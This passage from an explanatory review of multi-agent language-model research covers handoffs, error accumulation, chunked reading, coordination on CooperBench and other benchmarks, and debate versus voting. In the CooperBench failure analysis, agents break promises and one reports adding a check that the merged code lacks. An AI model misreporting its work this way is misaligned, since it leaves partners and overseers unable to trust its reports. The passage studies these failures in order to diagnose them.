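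Using a larger summarizer helped more than using a larger reader. Increasing the summarizer from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy on questions about patient records by 60%, while increasing the reader from 70 to 405 billion raised it by at most 12%.

### Does the inequality favor a single agent?

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use the inequality to argue that a single agent should do at least as well as a team with the same budget of *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. Blackwell's result on garblings implies that the lowest achievable error rate with the full context C is no higher than with only the message M.

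This argument has a gap, because an agent working alone never sees the reasoning behind a team's messages. The inequality shows that a final agent could do at least as well by reading all its teammates' reasoning as by reading only their messages. It doesn't show that a single agent would match it in either case. *PACE* (2026) adds that the argument requires a fixed token budget and a single agent whose reasoning doesn't get worse as its context grows. Teams can escape the limit when the task needs separate contexts or tools that run in parallel.

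Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue datasets, which require several facts in a row. In their pipeline, a planner splits the question into steps, one agent carries out each step, and a last agent assembles the answer. The prompts give each step agent the original question and all earlier outputs, but no documents. The models answer from what they learned in training, so a handoff can only leave out parts of an earlier agent's reasoning, not facts from a source.

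The table averages accuracy over four models and both question sets. In "parallel roles", two agents solve the question, one lists relevant facts, and one looks for pitfalls. Another agent then combines their work.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent (%) | Pipeline (%) | Parallel roles (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
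| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

The single agent scores highest at every limit above 100 tokens, but at 5,000 and 10,000 tokens it beats the best team by less than a point. Its lead over the pipeline depends on the model. At 10,000 tokens, a DeepSeek model scored 6 points higher alone than in the pipeline on FRAMES and 9 points higher on MuSiQue, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% on FRAMES in both setups.

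The pipeline's lead at 100 tokens comes mostly from the two Gemini models, for which the limit is only a guide. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 320 thinking tokens in the pipeline and 84 as a single agent, by Google's count, so the budgets weren't equal. At higher limits, the single agent often used fewer tokens than the teams. With a limit of 10,000, Qwen3 used about 1,300 tokens per FRAMES question as a single agent, 1,800 in the pipeline and 4,100 in debate.

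The errors show more directly whether handoffs lose answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 MuSiQue questions, and only the pipeline was right on 72. In 23 of the 124, the pipeline's reasoning contained the correct answer but its final answer did not. In the other 101, the correct answer never came up. Lost answers therefore explain less than a fifth of these failures, though this count would miss an intermediate fact that an agent failed to pass on. The pipeline also considered almost twice as many people, places and other entities per question, and Tran and Kiela conclude that it tends to drift from the question.

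They also damaged the models' reasoning text before the final answer, to imitate an agent that uses its context badly. The single agent did better than the pipeline when random tokens replaced 30% of the text, but worse at 70%. When they deleted tokens or inserted irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent still did better at the highest level of damage. Because these tests alter a model's reasoning text, they provide little evidence of how well it reads a long document.

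### How errors accumulate

Suppose a pipeline has five stages, and each turns a correct input into a wrong output 5% of the time. If no stage corrects an error from an earlier stage, the final output is correct with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Now let each later stage repair an inherited error with probability r. If e is the chance of introducing an error and cₖ is the probability that the output of stage k is correct, then

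cₖ = (1 − e)cₖ₋₁ + r(1 − cₖ₋₁), with c₀ = 1

The first term covers correct inputs that stay correct, and the second covers wrong inputs that the stage repairs.

| Correct after stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair (r = 0) | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% | 77% |
| Half of errors repaired (r = 0.5) | 95% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 91% |

If each stage repairs a fraction r of errors and spoils a fraction e of correct work, accuracy approaches r/(e + r) as stages are added. For reviewers that repair half of all errors but spoil 5% of correct work, that limit is 91%. An extra stage helps only if accuracy is below the limit, so such a reviewer would lower the accuracy of work that is already 95% correct.

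The model assumes that every output is right or wrong, that all stages have the same error and repair rates, and that these rates depend only on whether the input is right. Real errors are often related, since a difficult question can cause errors at several stages. An error may also become harder to notice once other work builds on it. If the error is a missing fact, a stage that can't consult the source can repair it only by guessing or by using its own knowledge.

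*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) reports a real case much like the row without repair. Each agent can hold only 8,000 tokens. It reads the next slice of a document, updates a running record, and delegates the rest to a new copy of itself. When the agents had to track the values of variables, they scored 100% on documents of up to 40,000 tokens, 92% at 80,000, 84% at 160,000 and 64% at 320,000.

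If the number of agents grows in proportion to the document's length and no agent repairs an error, doubling the length squares the score. A score of 64% at 320,000 tokens would then imply 80% at 160,000 and 89% at 80,000, which are close to the measured scores. However, each score is based on only five questions, and the model was trained on documents of at most 14,000 tokens, so the unfamiliar lengths may have added errors.

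### Reading a long text in pieces

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Agents*, introduced Chain-of-Agents, the system for long texts mentioned earlier. The software divides the text into chunks c₁ to c_l that each fit in one agent's context. Worker i receives the question q, its chunk and the previous worker's message, and writes a new message:

mᵢ = worker(q, cᵢ, mᵢ₋₁)

A manager then answers using the question and the last message. In one example, the question is which actress played her final film role in a 1964 film by the director of *Vera Cruz* and *Kiss Me Deadly*. The first worker finds that Robert Aldrich directed both. The second connects Aldrich to *Hush...Hush, Sweet Charlotte* and notes that Mary Astor appeared in it. The third finds nothing relevant and passes the answer on. If the workers had read in parallel, the second wouldn't have known that the director was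 Aldrich.

Zhang and colleagues compared the chain with two other methods. One gives the model as much of the text as fits, starting from the beginning. The other, *retrieval*, uses software to select the passages most similar to the question. The table shows scores with Google's Gemini Ultra. QuALITY is multiple choice, and the other tests score an answer by how many words it shares with the reference answer.

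| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 8,000 tokens | 40.6 | 23.6 | 7.7 | 57.4 |
| First 32,000 tokens | 45.1 | 27.9 | 7.2 | 58.6 |
| Retrieval, 8,000 tokens | 51.1 | 31.6 | 14.5 | 62.4 |
| Chain-of-Agents, 8,000 tokens per agent | 54.3 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 80.6 |

The chain's 18-point lead over retrieval on QuALITY probably comes mostly from writing out the evidence before answering, not from dividing the text, because QuALITY texts are short and needed only 1.3 workers on average. On NarrativeQA, which uses books and film scripts, the chain also beat Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reading whole texts that fit in its 200,000-token context, 24.4 to 7.2. But these scores measure word overlap, which penalizes correct answers given in long sentences, so answer style may account for part of the gap.

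To measure loss along the chain, the researchers compared the final answer with the best message any worker had written. The final answers scored about 1 to 4 points lower, a gap that doesn't include facts no worker wrote down. Reversing the reading order, so that workers read from the last chunk to the first, lowered another Google model's MuSiQue score from 37.1 to 29.8.

### What longer contexts have changed

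Context lengths have grown from 1,024 tokens in GPT-2 to a million or more. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions about full-length novels. When a novel fit in a model's context, the model scored 10.9 points higher on average by reading all of it than by using one round of retrieval, and 4.4 points higher than by searching repeatedly.

Smaller models still lose accuracy well before their context is full. In *PARSER*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) hid the evidence for HotpotQA questions in texts of increasing length. They compared MemAgent, which reads chunk by chunk and has extra training for the task, with reading the whole text at once.

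| Accuracy (%) by length of text | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 tokens | 896,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whole text | 82.0 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, whole text | 80.5 | 74.2 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, chunk by chunk | 81.3 | 77.9 | 72.9 |

Reading in pieces more than doubled the small model's accuracy on the longest texts, but the large model did even better by reading everything at once.

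Chunk-by-chunk reading can also force a worker to decide whether to keep a passage before knowing that it matters. This would happen in the Aldrich example if the passage about Astor came first. PARSER avoids this by having many agents read the chunks in parallel while a lead agent, which never sees the text, sends them questions. Because every chunk is still available, the lead agent can ask about Aldrich's films once it knows his name. At 896,000 tokens, PARSER beat the best chunk-by-chunk method by 12 points with the 4B model and took 78 seconds per question, compared with 876 for MemAgent.

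A single agent can also read selectively. In *You don't need long context* (2026), agents opened only the relevant parts of each document and summarized their own context when it filled up. On one test with several documents per question, they beat agents that received the full input, though they never held more than 16,000 to 48,000 tokens at once. Like a handoff between agents, such a summary can lose facts, but the agent can reopen the document.

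### What a handoff should contain

A designer can forward everything the earlier agents wrote or only part of it. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, compared these options in a pipeline where a planner drafts a plan, a critic comments on it, a refiner revises it and a solver answers. Their method, PACT, reduces each agent's output to a record with three fields:

- **Action:** what the agent did, or what the next agent should do.
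- **State:** the evidence or tool result that supports it.
- **Result:** the output itself, such as a fact or a revised plan.

In the film example, a record could contain the result "Robert Aldrich", a citation to the passage that names him as the director, and an instruction for the next agent to look for his 1964 film. The agents can still reason at length, but the software doesn't forward that reasoning.

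The table gives average accuracy on two math competitions, a graduate-level science test and a set of elementary science questions, followed by the average number of tokens per problem.

| What later agents receive | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 61.1%, 26,884 | 66.2%, 24,805 | 68.0%, 32,762 |
| Latest message only | 67.2%, 28,191 | 68.7%, 21,874 | 71.8%, 21,939 |
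| PACT records | 69.5%, 24,187 | 71.2%, 19,759 | 73.7%, 19,083 |

These models did worse with the full history than with the records, although an ideal reader would do at least as well with it. This suggests that the extra text distracted them or took up space they needed. With the 32B model, passing only the latest message achieved about two thirds of PACT's gain over the full history, so the three-field format accounts for less of that gain.

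Huang and colleagues tested the fields separately with two agents that each held half of the evidence and took turns. The 8B model's score fell from 69.9 to 64.9 without the action field and to 65.2 without the state field. When the agents sent only results, the score was 64.3 and they used 13% more tokens.

They also applied PACT to two coding systems in which an agent's earlier turns stay in its context. In OpenHands, it raised the number of solved software issues from 97 to 115 out of 500. In SWE-agent, it halved the input tokens, but the number solved fell from 128 to 121.

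### Adding agents to the sequence

In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents in a sequence from one to eight, all running on the same model. Each agent reads everything written so far and adds a response. After three rounds, the first agent writes the final answer. The agents speak more than once, so this is turn-taking exchange rather than a strict pipeline.

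With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy typically rose with the first few added agents and then fell, while with 7B and 8B models it only fell. In long sequences, accuracy dropped most on logic and algebra, and Llama 3.1 70B lost 27 points between one agent and eight. The recurrence above can't produce this rise and fall, because its fixed rates move accuracy steadily toward r/(e + r). If the pattern is real, agents must introduce more errors or repair fewer as the discussion grows.

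Li and colleagues tested whether longer contexts cause the decline by adding neutral filler to give every team the same context length. The pattern remained. On algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But they asked only 17 questions per subject and ran each three times, so these scores represent 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Filler is also easier to ignore than a teammate's plausible but wrong argument.

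The amount of reading grows more predictably. With n agents and three rounds, there are N = 3n messages. If all messages are the same length, the agents together read N(N + 1)/2 messages, counting repeats and the final reading. That is 21 messages for two agents and 300 for eight, so quadrupling the number of agents multiplies the reading by about 14.

### Handing over activations instead of text

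Agents can also exchange *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each token, a language model stores vectors called keys and values, which it uses to generate later tokens. Software can copy these vectors into the next agent's memory, so the sender doesn't have to write out its reasoning for the receiver to read.

In *Thought Blocks*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to produce a fixed-size block of keys and values in one step. Compared with agents that handed off text, agents using these blocks finished 8.6 times faster on average and wrote 46% fewer text tokens, while accuracy fell by 0.15 points.

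The two agents can run on models of different sizes. *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passed vectors from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B and beat text handoffs on all seven tests, by 1.3 to 8.6 points. The largest gain was on a science test, where accuracy rose from 46.0% to 54.5%. On a programming test, the smaller model did slightly better with no message than with a text message, so part of the gain there comes from avoiding an unhelpful text.

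The main disadvantage is that people can't read these messages. If a text handoff omits a fact, a developer can find the omission in the log, and a simple program can check that the required fields are present. J-Comm's messages include some readable tokens, but a person could not easily check them, because a message can have up to 400 positions, each with a list of 32 tokens and a number for each token.

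## Do agents that can message each other while working do better?

Messages help most when agents use them to agree on a simple choice before acting, and least when agents must combine detailed work without seeing each other's parts. Pairs of coding agents that could message each other freely succeeded about half as often as one agent doing the whole job, and no more often than pairs that couldn't send messages. But in a game with two moves, letting each player broadcast one word raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

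In one-round discussion and turn-taking, the software sets when each agent reads the other's output. Agents can also work at the same time and message each other whenever they choose.

### Two features in the same code

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the 652 tasks in *CooperBench* from 12 open-source code libraries. They wrote pools of features that could be added to the same version of a library, and checked that one program could contain all the features in a pool. Every pair of features from a pool is a task, so a pool of six gives 15 tasks. The features are small, with 52 changed lines on average, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict.

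Each agent receives the description of one feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can't see its partner's description or edits. It can send a message at any time, and the software inserts the message into the partner's next prompt.

When both agents have finished, the software combines their changes with Git, the tool programmers use to merge separate edits. If that doesn't produce a working program, the software keeps both agents' lines wherever they clash. Finally, a small model tries to resolve trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. In the single-agent baseline, one agent implements both features.

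| Model | One agent, both features (%) | Pair without messages (%) | Pair with messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Pairs did worse than one agent with every model, even though each agent could take up to 100 actions, which gave a pair twice as many in total. One agent can easily hold two small features in its context, so splitting the work on these tasks has little benefit. The tasks measure how much coordination hurts performance, but they don't test whether a team can take on a larger job.

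The agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. With four of the five models, messages significantly reduced merge conflicts, but they made no significant difference to success.

The merging procedure explains much of this. With an ordinary Git merge, messages raised the success rate of GPT-5 pairs from 13.9% to 20.4%. When the software also kept both agents' lines wherever they clashed, the rate was about 27% with or without messages, so the messages had mostly helped the agents avoid conflicts that software could resolve.

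### Where to edit and what to write

Khatua and colleagues distinguish *spatial coordination*, agreeing on who edits which lines, from *semantic coordination*, agreeing on what the code must do. In one of their examples, two agents each had to add an option to the `groupby` filter in Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. The filter can group a list of users by city. One agent's option, `case_sensitive`, determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. The other's, `reverse`, lists the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the opening lines of the same function.

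The two agents exchanged more than 3,000 words in ten messages, almost all about line numbers and who would edit first. The first agent correctly said that `case_sensitive` should be off by default, as it is in a similar filter. The second agent added both options to its copy to avoid a conflict, and reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

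The instructions may have encouraged this focus on line numbers. The agents were instructed to prevent merge conflicts and exchange exact file paths and line ranges, but they weren't asked to agree on default values or behavior. Khatua and colleagues report that improving the prompt helped only slightly. However, the revisions they describe addressed overlapping edits, missing status updates and agents that treated coordination as optional, so the result doesn't show how much it would help to ask agents to agree on default values or behavior.

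When an agent sent a plan in the first turn, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% of other runs. In runs without conflicts, agents also had a higher ratio of plans to questions (2.04, compared with 1.31 in runs with conflicts) and mentioned more line numbers.

These findings are correlations. An agent may ask many questions because it is already in trouble, which is how Khatua and colleagues interpret them. Early planning was associated with significantly fewer conflicts at seven of eight difficulty levels, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. But features that are easy to keep separate may also be easier to plan for. An experiment that required some pairs to plan first could test whether planning itself reduces conflicts.

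Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. In 42% of them, an agent announced what it was doing, but its partner worked as if it hadn't. In one run, an agent explained where it would insert a set of global filters, but the partner that was supposed to use them worked as if they wouldn't exist. In another 32%, an agent broke a promise. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the merged program didn't contain it. In the remaining 26%, the agents never exchanged the information they needed. For example, one agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply.

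*AECP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for coding agents, observes that in both of the first two causes, the agents communicated and then acted inconsistently with what they had communicated. Together these causes account for about three quarters of the 50 failures. Separate workspaces make such failures hard to catch, because an agent can't check a claim against its partner's code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact name and arguments of a function into their messages, so there is something specific to compare after the merge.

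### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

On CooperBench tasks, pairs of agents still trail a single agent, but the gap has narrowed from 20 percentage points with GPT-5 to 5 with a newer model. The newer pairs could also share code, however. In May 2026, the benchmark's own project, CooperBench (2026), reported that pairs using Git to exchange their work passed 51% of tasks, compared with 56% for one agent. *Relic* (2026), a paper on organizing agents, identifies the model as GPT-5.5.

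Much of this improvement may come from letting agents see their partner's edits instead of having to trust messages about them, but the results don't separate this from the effect of a better model. *Relic* also found that 183 of the 652 tasks were faulty. Pairs passed 59.1% of the remaining tasks and a single agent passed 66.3%, so the single agent's lead doesn't depend on the faulty ones.

The gap remains large on harder cases where agents can't see each other's edits. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of coding tasks, with two kinds of pairs. In complementary pairs, the agents' code must share an interface, as when one agent writes a lookup function and the other uses its result. In contradictory pairs, both agents must change the same code. A single program can satisfy both tasks, but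 the agents' separate solutions fail when software merges them.

The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Cost is a weighted token count for the contradictory pairs, relative to one agent.

| Arrangement | Contradictory (%) | Complementary (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62 | 86 | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 | 1.18 |
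| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 1.17 |
| In parallel, aware of each other, no messages | 26 | 60 | 1.14 |
| In parallel, free messages | 20 | 63 | 1.42 |
| In parallel, told to agree on each change | 22 | 71 | 1.63 |
| In parallel, with messages and the partner's task | 56 | 83 | 2.74 |

Agents that knew about their partner did little better when they could also message each other freely. The best version of messaging, which gave agents separate inboxes and told them to agree on each change, reached 32% and 77%. Six combinations of open-weight models and agent software showed much the same pattern, averaging 24% on contradictory pairs with free messages and 60% with a single agent.

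In 88% of their conversations about contradictory tasks, the Claude agents discussed the code that both had to change, and in 59% they reached a concrete agreement. But the software in this experiment didn't insert messages into the partner's prompt, so agents had to check for them. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. Even when agents reached a sound agreement, their edits could clash because they chose different variable names, quotation marks or import orders.

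Telling each agent its partner's task helped far more than giving it a way to send messages. In 85% of these conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents put one of them in charge of the contested code, and conflicts fell from 67% to 18% of runs. Runs where one agent was in charge passed more often than runs where neither was (61% against 29%), though pairs that agree on who is in charge may also be better coordinated in other ways. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew.

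Agents working one after the other cost about as much as agents working in parallel without messages, and recovered most of the lost success. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) reports a similar result on 14 closely linked tasks. A sequence of agents with a written contract solved eight, a single agent solved five, and agents working in parallel solved two.

Mediratta and colleagues also tried showing the second agent the history of its partner's edits. The second agent overwrote its partner's work in 30% of handoffs with the history and 15% without it. The transcripts suggest that agents with the history compared the edits attributed to their partner with their own task, took them for failed attempts, and replaced them. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it.

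### Two halves of a maze

Coding agents assigned different features may neglect their partner's task. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave both agents the same goal of finding a route through a maze. As in Shi and colleagues' maze test, each agent's map showed only about half the cells, and both agents had to agree on every move. They could write whatever they liked in their messages to each other.

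A third model reads the conversation and extracts the route. If the shortest path has *a* steps and the agents' route ends *b* steps from the goal, the score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. For example, if the shortest path has eight steps and the route ends two steps from the goal, the score is 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues first tested 32 models alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. About a third did worse with the half-maps, which shows that combining them adds difficulty. They then paired each model with a copy of itself, and nearly all scored lower than they had alone. A single agent with both half-maps has the same information as the pair, so the further drop comes from having to collaborate.

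One pair of Grok 3 agents failed because the first agent gave positions as (row, column) and the second read them as (column, row). The agents didn't notice because the start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same either way.

When two different models worked together, their score depended on which one spoke first. Two copies of OpenAI's o3 scored 0.88, and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. A mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, listing every cell on its map and asking for the missing ones. But when GPT-4.1-mini opened by suggesting a move to the right, o3 agreed and continued one step at a time.

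This led the researchers to try a *relay*, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker one takes over. o3 sent one message, and then a second copy of the weak model replaced it for the rest of the maze. This greatly improved the results of both weak models they tested. When two weak agents started and o3 replaced one of them later, the results were worse the longer the weak agents had talked.

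Davidson and colleagues attribute the gain to the shared coordinate system, but a message like the one they show also gives the weak agent the missing half of the map in a form it can use. A relay in which o3 defined the coordinates but left out the cells would test whether the coordinates or the cells matter more. Their relay changes only the opening of the conversation, whereas Shi and colleagues corrected every report.

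Some agents also handled disagreement well. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map and proposed going back, xAI's Grok 3 mini pointed out that this contradicted an earlier message, and Gemini corrected itself. When Grok 3 mini started, it scored between 0.82 and 0.90 with each of four partners. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best pairs were already close to a perfect score, so the mazes may be too easy to show a gap with newer models.

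### One word before a hunt

A little communication is enough when all players want the same outcome but can't be sure the others will cooperate. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested this with Stag Hunt, a standard game in which players choose at the same time whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four players choose the stag, each earns 10 points. If anyone chooses the hare, the stag hunters earn nothing and each hare hunter earns 3.

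Suppose a player thinks that each of the other three will independently choose the stag with probability q. Choosing the stag then earns 10q³ on average, while choosing the hare always earns 3, so the stag is the better choice only if q is above about 0.67. A player who is 60% confident in each of the others should therefore choose the hare, even though all four would prefer the stag.

In groups of four different models, cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% when each agent could broadcast one word before choosing. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%.

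The most common word was "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well because they don't name an action. The players also have reason to believe "stag", because a player who plans to hunt a hare earns 3 points whatever the others do and so gains nothing by misleading them. All four see the same words before they choose, which brings their intentions close to common knowledge.

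The experiment is mainly informative about agents from different developers, because a designer who controls all four prompts could probably tell every agent to hunt the stag. It used four older open models, including Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. Madmoun and Lahlou repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI models, but that experiment used a different game.

That game shows how the benefit of messaging depends on shared interests. Players contribute tokens to a common pot, the software multiplies the pot and divides it equally, and players can then pay to punish one another. With a multiplier of 1.6, a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each one contributed. Messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184 to 128 tokens, as agents that signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, a player gets back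 the whole token and so loses nothing by contributing. Messages then raised the contribution rate from 55% to 100% and the average payoff from 458 to 480 tokens.

### Chat in a long game

Messages can also help with longer work if agents depend on one another throughout. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game. In one of the 100 tasks, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge weapons. No agent has all the necessary skills. The tasks allow 25 to 55 rounds, and an agent takes one action per round, so an agent that sends a message can't do anything else that round.

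| Model | Messages per task | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 7.5 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.0 | 52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.6 | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 44.1 | 36 |

GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini but solved fewer tasks. On the tasks it failed, 26% of its actions were chat. DeepSeek sent the fewest messages and sent its first in round 5 on average, while the other models started in the first two rounds. But the models also differ in ability, so the table doesn't show how many messages are best.

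Switching off messaging for one model is a better test. Without it, Gemini teams solved 22.9% of tasks. A single agent with all the roles and items solved 28.6%, though it had at most a third as many actions as a team if both had the same number of rounds. Teams did best, at 60.0%, when one agent could read all messages and coordinate the others.

These three percentages are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that Shu and colleagues measured them on a smaller set of tasks. On a 35-task subset they used elsewhere, ordinary teams with chat scored 54.3%. If the tasks are the same, chat raised the number solved from 8 to 19, and the coordinating agent added only two more.

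Giving silent teams a plan written by people didn't help. Teams with the plan solved 17.6% of tasks, only about two tasks fewer than silent teams without one. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents with a fixed plan got stuck when a step depended on a teammate whose progress they couldn't check. Agents that could exchange messages could find out about a teammate's progress and change the plan.

Agents still misjudged what their teammates had done. In Gemini's conversations, 38% of the message errors that Shu and colleagues classified were outdated or redundant messages. In one case, an agent asked whether a teammate had the sticks for a staff that had already been made.

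### Why one word can do more than a long conversation

In a Stag Hunt, a player needs to know only which of two actions the others will take, and they can tell it in one word. Agents writing code together have to match on many details. Suppose two functions work together only if the agents choose the same name, argument order, default value and return type, and each detail matches independently with probability 0.8. All four then match 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. If the agents agree on one detail by message, this rises to 51%, but it stays at 41% if they discuss only who edits which lines.

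A message must also arrive before the recipient has done work that it would have to redo. In Stag Hunt, the software delivers every message before any agent acts. In AgentWorld, an agent that learns late that a teammate needs coal can still deliver it in a later round. A coding agent that learns late about an interface may have to rewrite finished work, and most of the messages that Mediratta and colleagues tracked went unread until after the recipient had started editing.

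Not communicating also hurts agents more in some tasks than in others. An AgentWorld smith can't forge anything until someone brings iron, and chat is the most direct way to ask for it. A CooperBench agent can finish its own feature without help and see no sign in its own work that the merged program will fail. Assigning the contested code to one agent avoids much of this difficulty, because that agent can choose the details without having to match a partner's.

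## Does discussion help when every agent has the same information?

Agents with the same information usually gain little from discussion beyond what they would gain by voting on their first answers. In one comparison over seven benchmarks, two rounds of debate raised a small model's accuracy from 72% to 74%, while a vote without debate raised it to 77%. Discussion can improve on a vote when agents recognize a good argument more reliably than they can find one, or when developers train them to discuss.

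These agents all have the same information and answer the same question, unlike coding agents that each rewrite their own part of the code. So a message can add only a different line of reasoning.

### From independent answers to a debate

*Multi-agent debate* usually follows the schedule of one-round discussion, sometimes with more rounds. The agents answer a question independently, read one another's answers and reasoning, and update their own. The software then takes a majority vote, or another model, the judge, chooses the final answer.

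*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. In one of its examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent makes an algebra mistake and answers 225 gems. The other calculates that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading this, the first agent accepts the 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. It reaches 595 in the next round.

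The table shows results for three copies of ChatGPT that debated for two rounds.

| Method | Arithmetic (%) | Grade-school math (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.0 | 77.0 |
| Single agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Vote among three agents | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| Debate among three agents | 81.8 | 85.0 |

Debate clearly beat the vote on arithmetic. On grade-school math it led by 4 points, about the same as the uncertainty in each score. Du and colleagues also found questions where every agent started with a wrong answer but the debate ended with the right one, which a vote on the first answers cannot do.

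Unlike a single agent, a debating team produces several answers, and its members read one another's reasoning. Only a comparison between the team's final answer and a vote on its members' first answers isolates the effect of that reading.

### How much a vote achieves by itself

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if three, four or five agents are right:

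10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The vote is therefore right about 68% of the time. With 25 such agents it would be right 85% of the time, and with enough agents it would almost always be right.

However, copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Each still averages 60%, but a vote among five gets 94% of the easier questions and 32% of the harder ones, or 63% overall. A very large team would get all the easier questions right and all the harder ones wrong, so it would score 50%, which is lower than a single agent's average.

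*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula for how much X̄, the share of agents that are right, varies from question to question:

Var(X̄) = p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents, p is each agent's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between two agents being right. In the example ρ is 1/6, so the share varies as much with five agents as it would with three independent ones. Even with unlimited agents, it would vary as much as with six independent ones.

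Using different models removes only part of this correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

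A vote can do worse than the best voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. Choosing models that seem likely to fail on different questions helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that teams chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, by at most 4.3 per 100 questions.

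At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. If that model could convince the others, discussion would be far more accurate than a vote.

### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that debate does not make the average agent more accurate. In their model, an agent's belief is a count for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it has read, including its own.

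Suppose each of five agents starts with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each agent then adds all five answers to its counts. On average, three of the answers are right, which gives each agent six counts out of ten for the right answer, still 60%. If four answers happen to be right, each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all outcomes, the belief stays at 60%.

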